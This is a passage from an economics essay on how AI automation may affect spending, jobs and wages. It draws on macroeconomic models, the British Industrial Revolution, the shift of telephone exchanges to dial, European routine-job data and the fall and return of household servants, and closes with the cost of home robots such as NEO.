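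### Why owners would probably keep spending or investing

Imas doesn't expect this, because he thinks AI will take over work gradually and governments would act before the economy shrank. He and Trammell also doubt that owners would run out of things to buy or invest in. People a few generations ago didn't know they would want air conditioning or video games. Some future owners might spend heavily on treatments to extend their lives, while others may prefer to invest. As Patel pointed out, Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but he lets the company build more data centres.

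Patel also asked Imas about a widely shared scenario by Citrini, an investment research firm, in which AI replaces white-collar workers and the loss of their salaries cuts spending enough to cause a recession. Imas accepts that people could lose jobs faster than they find new ones. But he disputes that the economy would shrink, because AI would be increasing how much the economy can produce. There was no such increase in the Great Depression, the usual example of a collapse in demand.

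A lasting collapse is unlikely for these reasons, but a smaller slump could happen under much weaker conditions. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend all their wages and the richest 10% own the capital. The owners always want to consume more, but they also like holding wealth and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In the model, AI raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's productive capacity by 10%.

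The outcome depends on the central bank. If it keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, the shift of income reduces spending, and firms invest too little to use the new technology fully. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output ends up 7% lower and workers' consumption about 12% lower. Each firm gains from automating, but it also takes wages from other firms' customers. When enough firms automate, sales can fall even for some of them.

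If the central bank instead changes interest rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%. Workers' consumption ends up about 4.5% higher, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. But their consumption falls in the first years, because their share shrinks immediately, while firms need time to build the capital that raises output.

Prices may not fall during those years either. Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so everyone can keep a job only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut money wages, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. Fornaro and Wolf therefore expect a central bank that protects jobs to face more inflation at first. This weakens Andreessen's argument, since workers could face lower real pay before any large fall in prices. Later, weak spending by workers can push the interest rate needed for full employment below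 zero, where central banks can do little.

Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they note that faster scientific progress could raise spending instead. Their 3-point shift in income is much smaller than Imas's 55-point collapse, but it is the more useful warning because it shows that a country could have an AI slump even if most work remained. Its government and central bank would have ways to fight the slump.

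### Decline through too little saving

Output could also fall because people save too little. Seth Benzell and colleagues model this in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarises in the same essay. In their model, the economy produces corn, which stands for anything that machines and software can make, and prayers, which stand for services that need a person. Some workers can write software or provide prayers, while others can only provide prayers. Everyone works when young, saves part of their wages and lives on the savings when old.

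Suppose software starts to last longer. Programmers benefit at first because their code keeps earning money for years, so their wages rise and they save more. But the old code piles up and competes with new code. Once a chess program easily beats every human, for instance, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers switch to providing prayers, which lowers pay there too. Young people on lower wages save less, so the country has less money to spend on machines and buildings. Wages then fall again because workers have less equipment and fewer buildings to work with.

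In one simulation where young people save little of their income, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Wages end up 25% lower and the stock of physical capital 65% lower, although the country has more software than ever. When people save much more in the same simulation, later generations are permanently better off. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) similarly finds, in a related model, that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when saving is low. In some cases, a small improvement in robots leaves people worse off, while a large one eventually makes them better off.

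This decline is slow because one period in "Robots Are Us" lasts 30 to 40 years. It also depends on income moving from young savers to older people who spend it. The opposite shift, towards people who save, causes demand to collapse. If owners put most of their income into new data centres, a shortage of capital would be unlikely. If they spent nearly all of it, firms would have plenty of customers but less money to invest. The same owners therefore can't cause a capital shortage and a collapse in demand at the same time.

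### What "widely shared" has to mean

AI can probably increase total output without making most people richer, although people often argue that prosperity depends on widely shared income. Even if workers' spending falls, owners can keep the economy growing by buying new things or investing. Governments and central banks may have to prevent a slump along the way.

The claim is closer to the truth for living standards. A worker without other income gains from cheaper goods only if her pay falls less than the prices of what she buys. She doesn't need an equal share of the gains, or even a constant one. According to the evidence from Jaravel and from Murphy and colleagues, her purchasing power also affects which goods get cheaper, because firms have less reason to develop products for people who can't pay for them.

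Suppose a country has 90 workers who each earn $1,000 a week and 10 owners who each receive $6,000. Everyone buys the same basket as the worker at the start of this section, so AI cuts its cost by 25%. Output, measured at the old prices, rises by 50%. The table shows the results at three levels of pay.

| Weekly pay after AI | Change in a worker's purchasing power | Labour share (60% before) | Change in an owner's purchasing power |
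|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | −20% | 32% | +155% |
| $750 | None | 40% | +125% |
| $1,125 | +50% | 60% | +50% |

If workers earn $600 a week, nine in ten people are poorer than before AI, even though the country produces 50% more. At $750, workers can buy the same amount as before, while each owner can buy more than twice as much as before. All 90 workers have jobs in each case, but their pay keeps up with average living standards only if it reaches about $1,125. Prices fall by the same amount in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the wage employers have to pay.

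## Who gained from earlier waves of automation

Britain became much richer during the early Industrial Revolution while its workers gained little. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. The rate of profit doubled, and owners of capital took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landlords. Wages mostly caught up between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. By 1900, real wages were about two and a half times their 1780 level, having grown nearly as much as output per worker over the 120 years.

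Allen thinks the delay was part of how the economy grew. New machinery made capital more profitable, and most of the country's savings came out of those profits. Mill owners reinvested their profits, and once Britain had built enough mills, railways and towns, each worker could produce more and employers had to pay more to attract staff. The rise in pay depended on the machines needing people to run them, and a data centre run by robots wouldn't need them.

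Historians still disagree about how much workers gained. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein (1998) rebuilt the figures for pay and prices, allowed for unemployment and the number of dependants, and found that the average working-class family's living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen's figure of 12% relies on Feinstein's wage series. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) looked at workers on annual contracts and concluded that daily wages understate incomes, because people were working more days a year. If they are right, families had more to spend but worked longer for it. Historians disagree much less about the strong rise in wages after about 1850.

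### The handloom weavers

A whole trade can be ruined without the average showing it. Cotton weavers gained from automation at first. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and because people still had to weave it by hand, weavers' earnings rose sharply. Allen argued in 2018 that these high earnings helped to destroy the trade, since they made it more profitable to develop a machine to replace the weavers.

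Handloom weavers' pay collapsed before the power loom had spread very far. They earned roughly 20 shillings a week in 1806 and about 8 in 1820, when Britain had around 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. By 1850 only about 43,000 handloom weavers were left. The new weaving sheds created jobs, but mostly for women and young people.

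Programmers who review AI-written code may now be in a similar position to weavers in 1800, because a machine produces more and more of the material they work on. This partial automation could make their skill more valuable for a time, but that would give AI companies a stronger reason to automate reviewing too.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, they add that factories put workers under close supervision in unhealthy buildings, conditions that wage figures don't measure. In their view, automation raises wages only when it also brings new tasks for people or enough hiring in related industries, and when workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. The early weavers had little such power because unions were illegal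 until 1824 and few working men could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI could likewise raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse.

Their conditions fit the British record, but so do other explanations. Between the 1840s and the 1880s, Britain built railways, began importing cheap grain, gave unions more legal protection and let many more men vote. One country's history can't show how much each change contributed to higher wages.

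### What happened to the telephone operators

American telephone exchanges are a cleaner test because similar cities automated at different times. Lawrence, a Massachusetts mill town, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get them until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and newspaper reports to date the switch to dial in 261 towns and small cities, and compared these with more than 2,500 others that had not automated by 1940.

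In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. (AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired no Black operators until after 1940.) Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven women in this group born around 1900 did the job at some point. When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

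Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 female telephone operators from one census to the next, including those who married and changed their surnames. They compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. The 5% figure is based on typical pay in each occupation, so it doesn't include any pay cuts within an occupation.

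These losses are averages that include many women who would have left paid work within ten years anyway. Women who had hoped to make a career of it lost more. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 of them had jobs, 18 with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who had reached it before. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more took lower-paid work serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages had fallen, though pay data from the period are limited.

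This recovery seems to have come from employers finding new uses for young women who were now available, since most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Lower prices don't explain it, because dial telephones did little for the productivity of other businesses. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had cut spending. Employers needed customers before they would create new jobs. They also needed work that a typist could do and a machine couldn't, which was easy to find in a 1930s office.

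The study compares groups of workers and doesn't track where AT&T's savings went. In cities, AT&T was usually the only telephone provider, so competition would not have forced it to pass the savings on to customers.

### How Europe gained jobs between 1999 and 2010

In *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019) tried to find out whether lower prices create enough work across an economy, which a study of one occupation can't show. They studied 238 regions in 27 European countries, looking at technology that replaces *routine* work, meaning tasks that follow set rules a computer can carry out. The routine jobs in their data are those of office clerks and machine operators, who made up 22% of workers in the average region.

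They divided the economy into industries that sell to other regions, such as manufacturing, finance and transport, and industries that mostly serve local people, such as shops, restaurants, building, schools and health care. An insurance company that replaces clerks with software illustrates the three effects they measured:

- **Displacement:** The software does the clerks' work, and the clerks lose their jobs.
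- **Lower prices:** The insurer's costs fall, so it charges less, sells more policies and hires people for the work that software can't do.
- **Local spending:** The extra sales bring more income into the region, and people spend part of it in local restaurants and shops, which hire more staff.

The raw data already suggest this pattern. In regions where the initial share of routine jobs was one percentage point higher, employment in industries that sell to other regions fell by an extra 0.12% to 0.24% a year, while employment in local services grew by an extra 0.18% to 0.27% a year. Total employment did not clearly differ.

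To separate the effects, Gregory and colleagues estimated how fast technology was replacing routine workers and how much sales rose when costs fell. A 1% fall in a region's costs raised its sales to other regions by about 1.5%. They then used these estimates in a model of the European economy to calculate how many jobs were due to each effect.

The researchers had no data on where companies' profits went, so they worked out two extreme cases. In one, people spend all the profits in the region that produced them. In the other, the profits leave Europe, so only wages support local spending.

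| Change in jobs, 1999–2010 | Profits spent locally | Profits leave Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced by technology | −6.03 million | −6.03 million |
| Created by lower prices | +9.08 million | +9.08 million |
| Created by local spending | +16.59 million | +9.15 million |
| Net change | +19.64 million | +12.20 million |

If people spent the profits locally, technology created more than four jobs for each one it displaced, and accounted for most of the 23 million jobs that these countries added. Most of the gain was outside the industries that automated. If the profits left Europe, the net gain was 7.4 million jobs (38%) smaller. The rough halving that Gregory and colleagues describe is in the number of extra workers employers would want at unchanged wages. Some of that demand raises pay instead of employment, because only so many more people want a job.

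Both totals are very uncertain. If profits were spent locally, the middle 90% of the simulations gave a gain of 4 million to 102 million jobs. If profits left Europe, the range was from a loss of 6 million to a gain of 75 million jobs.

### When the destination of profits decides the result

The equations behind these totals show more clearly when distribution matters. Europe's figures imply about 2.48 jobs in total for every job in the industries that sell to other regions. If *e* is the price elasticity of those industries' sales, then for every 100 jobs displaced, the change in the number of workers employers want is roughly

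profits spent locally: 100 × (2.48*e* − 1)

profits leave: 100 × 2.48 × (*e* − 1)

This assumes that wages don't change and that routine workers earn the same as others. The table applies the formulas to elasticities other than the estimated 1.5.

| Price elasticity | Profits spent locally | Profits leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +272 | +124 |
| 1.0 | +148 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +74 | −74 |
| 0.5 | +24 | −124 |
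| 0.2 | −50 | −198 |

When the elasticity of demand is above 1, automation adds jobs whether or not the profit is spent locally, and when it is below about 0.4, automation removes jobs either way. Between those values, automation adds jobs only if enough of the profit is spent locally. The hopeful and pessimistic arguments can therefore both be correct, for different products or at different stages of the same product's life. In Bessen's history of cotton, steel and cars, elasticity started above 2 and ended below 0.2.

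This is the most direct test available of the claim that jobs depend on who receives the gains, but it is a model calculation, not an observation of what happened when profits went to different people. It also treats profits as either spent in full or gone. The owners in Imas's and Fornaro and Wolf's models stay in the country but save more than workers do, so they would fall between these two cases.

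The elasticity of 1.5 may also be too high for Europe as a whole. It measures how buyers respond when one region's costs fall, and some of those buyers have switched from another region. The calculation doesn't appear to subtract the sales the other region loses. If costs fell everywhere at once and the true elasticity were closer to 1, the net gain would nearly disappear in the case where profits leave. The model's predictions explain only 8% of the variation in regions' actual employment growth, or 31% without the most extreme regions. The later journal version, by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022), covers trade between regions in more depth. It still finds a net gain in jobs that depends on who receives the income.

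The totals don't show what the new jobs paid. For example, a bank clerk who became a waiter counts as one job lost and one gained.

### Jobs came back, but labour's share did not

David Autor and Anna Salomons, in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), studied income as well as jobs in 28 industries across 18 rich countries from 1970 onwards. They measured automation by productivity gains that appeared in the same industry across many countries, since these probably came from shared technology and not from one country's boom.

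They found that industries employed fewer people as they automated, but that job gains elsewhere more than offset the loss. Industries that bought their cheaper products expanded, and higher incomes raised spending in general. The automating industries also paid a smaller share of their income to workers, and other industries did not offset that decline. An economy can therefore recover all the jobs it lost while workers' share of total income falls, though average pay may still rise, as Autor and Kausik showed.

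Their measure covers any improvement in productivity, including better management, so not all of the effect is due to machines. Autor and Salomons also couldn't explain why the labour share fell faster in the 2000s. Bruegel (2022), a Brussels research institute, cites another explanation from a 2020 paper in which Autor and other colleagues argue that a few "superstar" firms, which pay out less of their income in wages, have taken over more of their markets and charge higher markups. If so, stronger competition could restore part of the labour share, but it would do less if the share fell because machines now do more of the work.

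### Was it technology or bargaining power?

The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group close to the trade unions, thinks technology gets too much of the blame for inequality. Since 1979, wages have grown about as fast as productivity only for the best-paid tenth of American workers. The institute attributes this to policies that weakened unions, left the minimum wage unchanged for years and allowed long periods of high unemployment.

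The institute's best evidence is from the late 1990s, when the internet spread through the economy and productivity grew quickly, yet most workers got good pay rises. It says this happened because unemployment was low enough for workers to have other offers. It also cites the slow recovery of the 2010s, when employers used software to reject applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. Banning the software would only have changed which applicants got the few jobs available, whereas more spending in the economy would have created more jobs.

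The disagreement is about how employers set wages. In a fully competitive market, a worker who is paid too little moves to another firm, so a fall in her pay must mean that demand for her skills has fallen or that more people now have them. In practice, changing jobs may mean a new commute, new childcare and different health insurance. These difficulties let an employer pay a worker less than her work is worth without losing her. Her pay can then fall because her bargaining position has weakened, even if her skills are as useful as before. The institute argues that many studies blaming technology simply assumed a competitive market and inferred a fall in demand from the fall in wages.

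Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) measured automation more directly. They grouped workers by age, sex, education and ethnicity, and estimated how much of each group's work was in routine jobs in automating industries. The most exposed groups had the worst wage growth, and Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that automation explains 50% to 70% of the changes in America's wage structure between 1980 and 2016. This is stronger evidence than the studies the institute criticises, but it isn't conclusive, because one of the signs of automation they used was a falling labour share in an industry, which weaker unions could also cause.

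Technology and bargaining power also affect each other. An employer can get people to work hard by paying them enough that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Software that makes close monitoring cheap reduces the need to pay well. The Economic Policy Institute accepts that employers use technology this way, but says the underlying problem is their power.

The institute recommends strengthening workers' bargaining power in general instead of writing special rules for AI. This would help most in jobs where employers still need people. A care home that can't replace its carers would have to pay a higher union wage or close beds, but an accounting firm that could replace its bookkeepers with AI might do so sooner if their wages rose. The institute admits that AI could be the first technology to harm most workers, though it sees no evidence of this so far.

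### How far AI resembles these cases

In each of these cases, people moved into work that the new machines couldn't do. Young women who would have been operators became typists, and European regions that lost clerks gained jobs in shops, restaurants and hospitals. AI can already do much of a typist's or a clerk's work, so fewer office jobs may be open to the people it displaces. They can still move into hospital and restaurant work as long as robots are worse or more expensive than people.

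Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI may affect a much larger share of workers than dial telephones did, but they see differences that favour today's workers. Mechanical switching only replaced operators, while AI also helps people do their jobs. They also doubt that AI will eliminate many occupations as abruptly as telephone exchanges dismissed their operators.

AI may spread faster than mechanical telephone switching did, which would be less favourable for workers. Inventors had a working mechanical exchange in the 1890s, but only 32% of AT&T's telephones used dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last ones switched in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganise its business around the new machines. Even then, automation was profitable only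 in larger markets. The small rise in software releases suggests that firms adopting AI have similar trouble fitting it into their other work. But they don't need to install new equipment in every customer's home, and a small firm can buy the same AI as a large one.

AI may also change where the profits go. When a European insurer replaced clerks with its own software in 2005, its shareholders might have lived nearby. If it now rents AI from an American company, part of the money it used to pay clerks goes abroad. That moves its region closer to the case in which profits leave Europe and the number of new jobs depends much more on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

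## Why household servants disappeared and came back

Servants became a smaller share of the population in Britain, Germany and the United States during the first half of the twentieth century, although Marx had expected machines to keep enlarging the servant class. The number of American servants fell from almost 12 per 100 households in 1900 to 3.5 in 1950, according to a working paper by Krenz and Strulik (2022). The share later began to grow again, at least in the United States. In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) attribute both changes to automation. Machines in the home took over servants' tasks until about 1960, and after that machines in firms widened the gap between high and low pay, so more families could afford to hire servants.

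### When a family hires

For each household task in the model, a family uses a machine, hires a servant or does the work itself. A family that already employs a servant decides by comparing the servant's wage with the cost of a machine, so a laundress loses her job once a machine can wash for less than she charges. A family that does its own housework decides by comparing a servant's wage with what its members could earn in the same time.

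The second comparison gives a hiring threshold:

servant's productivity × (buyer's wage ÷ servant's wage) − 1

Productivity here means how much housework a servant does in an hour compared with what the family would do in the same time. The working paper sets it at 0.92. If a servant charges $20 an hour and the buyer earns $30, each hour she works saves the buyer 0.92 hours, worth $27.60. The buyer gains $7.60, or 38 cents per dollar of wages.

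| Buyer's hourly wage | Servant's hourly wage | Wage ratio | Threshold (gain per dollar of wages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 1 | −0.08 |
| $21.74 | $20 | 1.09 | 0 |
| $30 | $20 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| $40 | $20 | 2 | 0.84 |

A family starts to gain from hiring a servant at a wage ratio of about 1.09, which is close to Gorz's condition with an allowance for the servant's speed. Most families would want more than a slight gain, because they have to find the servant, explain the work and put up with a stranger in the house. A family that sees these drawbacks as adding 50% to the wage wouldn't hire at a ratio of 1.5, but would at 2. As the pay gap widens, even families that dislike having servants begin to employ them.

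The formula works for a lawyer who can bill another hour, but less well for owners, since someone living on dividends gives up no wages by doing the dishes. Owners hire a servant if they value a free hour more than an hour of the servant's time costs, and very rich people nearly always do. They stop hiring when they have as much service as they want.

### Did the washing machine do it?

In *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940* (1946), the economist George Stigler pieced together the early figures from the census. He thought his totals might be 10% or 20% too low, which could explain why his figure for 1900 differs from the working paper's.

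| Year | American servants | Servants per 1,000 families |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.51 million | 94 |
| 1910 | 1.87 million | 93 |
| 1920 | 1.48 million | 61 |
| 1930 | 2.03 million | 68 |
| 1940 | 2.10 million | 60 |

The number of servants grew by more than a third over the forty years, but the number of families more than doubled. In Britain, the number of servants per 1,000 families fell from 192 in 1901 to 145 in 1931, and in Germany the ratio halved between 1895 and 1933.

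Household machines became cheaper and more common. An electric washing machine cost $46.95 in 1910, about twelve weeks' cash wages for a servant in Maine, who also got room and board. *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (Stigler, 1946) reports that the wholesale price of a standard washer fell from about $80 in 1926 to $30 in 1939, and that of a vacuum cleaner from $18 to $10. By the late 1930s Americans were buying around 1.5 million of each a year.

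But the dates don't fit the machine explanation well. Most of the decline in Stigler's series came between 1910 and 1920, even allowing for an undercount in 1920. Manufacturers sold only 70,000 washing machines in 1916 and 500,000 in 1919, in a country with 24 million families. The machines spread over the next twenty years, but the number of servants per family hardly changed. If Stigler's figure for 1940 and the working paper's for 1950 are roughly comparable, the next steep fall came in the 1940s. Both drops coincided with a world war, which gave women other jobs. Stigler suspected that major wars speed up the decline, provided former servants can find commercial jobs afterwards. Between 1939 and 1944, the number of servants fell by an estimated fifth in the United States and two-thirds in Britain.

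Laundry provides the strongest evidence that machines replaced servants. The number of laundresses and launderers in private service in America fell by three-fifths, from 528,000 in 1910 to 207,000 in 1940, while the number of cooks and other general servants rose by nearly half, from 1.21 million to 1.78 million. Commercial laundries must have taken some of the washing, but laundry was also the occupation most exposed to a new machine. Machines replaced laundresses but not cooks, which fits Bessen's finding that automation usually takes over part of the work.

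Families must also have wanted fewer servants. If servants had become scarce only because women preferred offices and factories, families would have bid up their pay. Stigler found that full-time female servants earned about 130% more in 1939 than in 1899, while national income per worker rose by about 140%. Appliances were one reason for the lower demand. Families also shrank from 4.6 people to 3.7, and they bought more of what servants used to make. Bakeries used 15% of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43% in 1939, and Americans' consumption of canned vegetables per person rose fivefold. About a fifth of urban families took in boarders or lodgers at the start of the century, but probably only 5% or 6% did by the mid-1930s, which left less cooking and cleaning to do.

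So the decline was partly a shift of jobs from household kitchens to bakeries and canneries. Like Gorz's canteens, a bakery fed many families at once, so its customers didn't have to earn more than the baker. Cheaper goods created work outside the home in this period, as the optimists would expect, and women probably preferred some of it to domestic service.

The machines freed less time than their sellers promised. In Krenz and Strulik's model, families kept adding new household tasks between 1900 and 1960, so the split between paid work and housework stayed almost the same. Someone who can wash clothes in a tenth of the time may start washing shirts after one day of wear instead of a week, and a person still has to sort and fold the laundry.

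### The women who left

Pay was not the only reason women took or avoided servants' jobs. In 1908 Maine's labour bureau found perhaps 10,000 permanent servants' jobs unfilled in the state's towns and cities. Servants there earned more than girls in shops and factories, and the bureau blamed snobbery for the shortage. Stigler pointed out that the state had only about 10,000 servants, so the employers with vacancies were presumably offering low wages. Even so, women who had a choice often avoided service. From 1900 onward, more than half of female servants were Black or immigrant women, whom many other employers refused to hire. By 1940 nearly half were Black.

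The number of servants kept falling even when demand for them recovered, partly because Black women were finding other jobs as the civil rights movement opened them up. *Never Obsolete* (2023), a history of American household workers since the Second World War, describes employment agencies that could not find enough cooks, cleaners and nannies. During the 1960s the share of families with an income of $10,000 or more, enough to hire a housekeeper, more than doubled, while the supply of live-in workers fell by over a quarter. One 24-year-old said in 1965 that she would rather stay jobless than be a "kitchen mechanic", a name given to household workers by a campaign to raise the job's status.

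The hiring threshold covers only the buyer's side. A wage ratio of 2 makes a family want a servant, but someone still has to accept the job at half the buyer's pay. In the 1960s, many of the women who had always taken such jobs found something better, as people who hold the hopeful view expect workers to do in a growing economy. A feudal split requires a large number of people to have no better option.

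From the 1920s to the 1960s, commentators misread the shortage of servants and predicted that appliances would end domestic service. The sociologist Lewis Coser called the servant's role obsolete in the early 1970s, just before the trend reversed, though he did foresee that caterers, dog walkers and cleaning services would take over many of the tasks. By 1976, nearly half of mothers with children under 18 went out to work, and well-off families began to hire immigrants, many of them without legal papers. *Never Obsolete* opens with a scene from the 1983 film *El Norte*, in which a Guatemalan maid in Los Angeles ignores her employer's new washing machine and scrubs the clothes by hand.

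### How wider pay gaps brought servants back

Krenz and Strulik attribute the return of servants after 1960 to automation in firms. In their model, automation raises the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones, so more families find it worthwhile to hire servants, and service becomes a better option for low-skilled workers than their alternatives.

American women's pay shows how large the shift could be. *How exceptional is the USA?* (Milkman, 2025) reports that real hourly earnings rose 59% between 1979 and 2017 for white women near the top of the pay scale (the 90th percentile). Near the bottom (the 10th percentile), they fell 3% for Black women and 8% for Latina women. If a well-paid white woman earned twice as much as a low-paid Black woman in 1979, she would have earned about 3.3 times as much in 2017. Her gain on each dollar of a servant's wages would have risen from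 84 cents to about $2.

Milkman dates the turn later than Krenz and Strulik do. By her account, domestic workers' share of the labour force fell from the 1930s to the mid-1970s, while incomes were becoming more equal, and began to recover in the 1980s, as inequality grew. Their share of women's employment doubled between 1980 and 2012. This timing fits an explanation based on inequality well, but it doesn't show that automation caused the inequality. Weaker unions or a lower minimum wage would also widen the pay gap and give families the same financial reason to hire.

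In the model in Krenz and Strulik's working paper, low-skilled wages fall by 5% between 1990 and 2020. Without servant jobs, they fall by 12%, because people who would have been cleaners and nannies compete for other work, which lowers pay in warehouses and kitchens too. Low-skilled wages in 2020 are therefore about 8% higher with servant jobs than without them. This estimate is only as reliable as the model, but it complicates the pessimistic view. Servant work can be a sign that low-paid workers are losing ground and still leave them better off than if nobody hired them. This falls far short of mass employment as strictly defined, because low-paid workers' pay falls while other people's rises.

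### Testing the link with inequality

Stigler had already noticed that richer countries didn't have more servants per person. He suggested that servants were common where many families were rich enough to hire them and many others were poor enough to take the work. He couldn't test this in 1946 because he had no adequate data on incomes.

In 1998 Ruth Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth argued that class inequality is a main cause of paid domestic work. Merita Jokela's 2015 study of 74 countries found that income inequality predicted the share of workers in domestic service better than anything else she measured. Immigration was a weaker predictor, and the proportion of old people made no significant difference once she allowed for the other factors. In 2020 the sociologist Mignon Duffy compared American cities and found that domestic work was more common where incomes were more polarised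 and more immigrants lived, but had little to do with how many people needed care or how many mothers had jobs.

Time diaries show the same pattern. *Income Inequality and Household Labor* combined American diaries from 2003 to 2013 with local data on inequality. Highly educated and high-income women did less housework than other women everywhere, but the difference was greater in more unequal areas.

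Comparisons between places can mislead because unequal cities differ from equal ones in many other ways. Servant work can also add to inequality, since a city that attracts thousands of low-paid nannies becomes more unequal. Krenz and Strulik improve on such comparisons by following the same American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2020. They found that automation was associated with greater inequality, and inequality with more servant work. However, one of their measures of inequality showed no link with servant work, so the result depends partly on the measure used.

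A larger difficulty is that much of the recent growth has been in home care. Milkman reports that more than half of American domestic workers now look after old or disabled people at home. The number of these carers more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, from 1.4 million to over 2.9 million, while the number of cleaners and nannies grew much more slowly. Many of the carers' clients are poor, and their carers' wages are paid by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. These clients don't need to earn more than a carer to have one. Ageing and the move away from nursing homes explain much of the national increase since 2014, though inequality may explain why some cities have more domestic workers than others.

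The comeback has been only partial. If carers number about 2.9 million and make up over half the total, America has fewer than 6 million domestic workers for roughly 130 million households. That is under 5 per 100 households, compared with almost 12 in 1900. Without carers, it would be little more than 2. These counts leave out couriers and other app workers, who do some of what an errand boy or a kitchen maid once did.

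Public money can also pay for servants of the older kind. Several European governments subsidise household services, and Milkman cites research by Clément Carbonnier and Nathalie Morel, who found that wealthier households benefit most and often would have hired the help anyway. In the formula, a subsidy has the same effect as a lower wage for the servant. If the state pays $5 of a $20 wage, the ratio for a buyer who earns $20 rises from 1 to 1.33, and the buyer gains 23 cents per dollar spent.

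### Servants by the errand

Apps change when hiring help is worth the money, because they split servant work into very small pieces. A family in 1900 that wanted its shopping carried home had to employ someone for the week, and would have paid for a lot of idle time. In 1965 three-fifths of American household jobs already took up no more than one day a week, and a courier now sells half an hour or less at a time.

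This can make hiring worthwhile even when the customer and the worker earn the same wage. Suppose a trip to the supermarket takes a customer 40 minutes, and a courier who collects two orders at once needs 50 minutes for both. Each customer uses 25 minutes of the courier's time, so the courier's productivity is 1.6 instead of 0.92. At equal wages the threshold is 0.6. If the app's fee adds 30% to the courier's wage, the customer still gains about 23 cents per dollar spent. Someone on an ordinary wage can therefore sensibly pay someone else on an ordinary wage to deliver groceries, though neither could sensibly hire the other as a private maid.

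App deliveries are therefore poor evidence of a split between a rich elite and low-paid servants unless the couriers also earn much less than their customers. A nanny or carer can't easily work for two households at once, and there the apps have mostly changed how families and workers find each other. But Milkman reports that most American families who hire a home carer privately still find one through people they know, and only a small but growing number use platforms such as Care.com. The influences Krenz and Strulik test in their model include the gig economy, automation and new household tasks.

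### What a home robot has to beat

The comparison that put laundresses out of work may soon apply to the rest of the household staff. The best-known robot that might replace them is NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X Technologies. Lacsina's *Meet NEO* gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month. It weighs about 30 kg and can lift 68 kg. The company aims to deliver it to the first American homes by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. Its competitors include Panther, a humanoid from UniX AI that is meant to make breakfast and clean rooms.

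NEO performed much less impressively in tests than its specifications suggested. DroneXL (2025) reports that when the Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, a person operated it remotely for every chore, watching the home through its cameras. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2026) lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among NEO's tasks, but adds that it moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help. Abdullahi explains in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that 1X planned to have remote operators partly control the first robots it sold so that the AI could learn from real homes.

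Operating a household robot remotely is still servant work. If the operator earns as much as a cleaner, the customer or the company has to pay for the machine on top of that wage. But the operator could live in a country where wages are much lower, and then the relevant wage ratio is between the two countries. Remote operation could give rich households access to foreign workers without migration, but it would also let a stranger see inside their homes.

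The sums change if the robot can work alone. At $499 a month, it costs about as much as 25 hours of a cleaner who charges $20 an hour. If it ran for four hours a day, it would work about 120 hours a month. The table shows what it would then cost to have the robot do the work a cleaner does in an hour, ignoring electricity and repairs and assuming the household has enough work to fill the robot's time.

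| Robot's speed compared with a cleaner | Cost of work a cleaner does in an hour |
|---|---|
| Same speed | $4.16 |
| Half | $8.32 |
| A fifth | $20.79 |
| A tenth | $41.58 |

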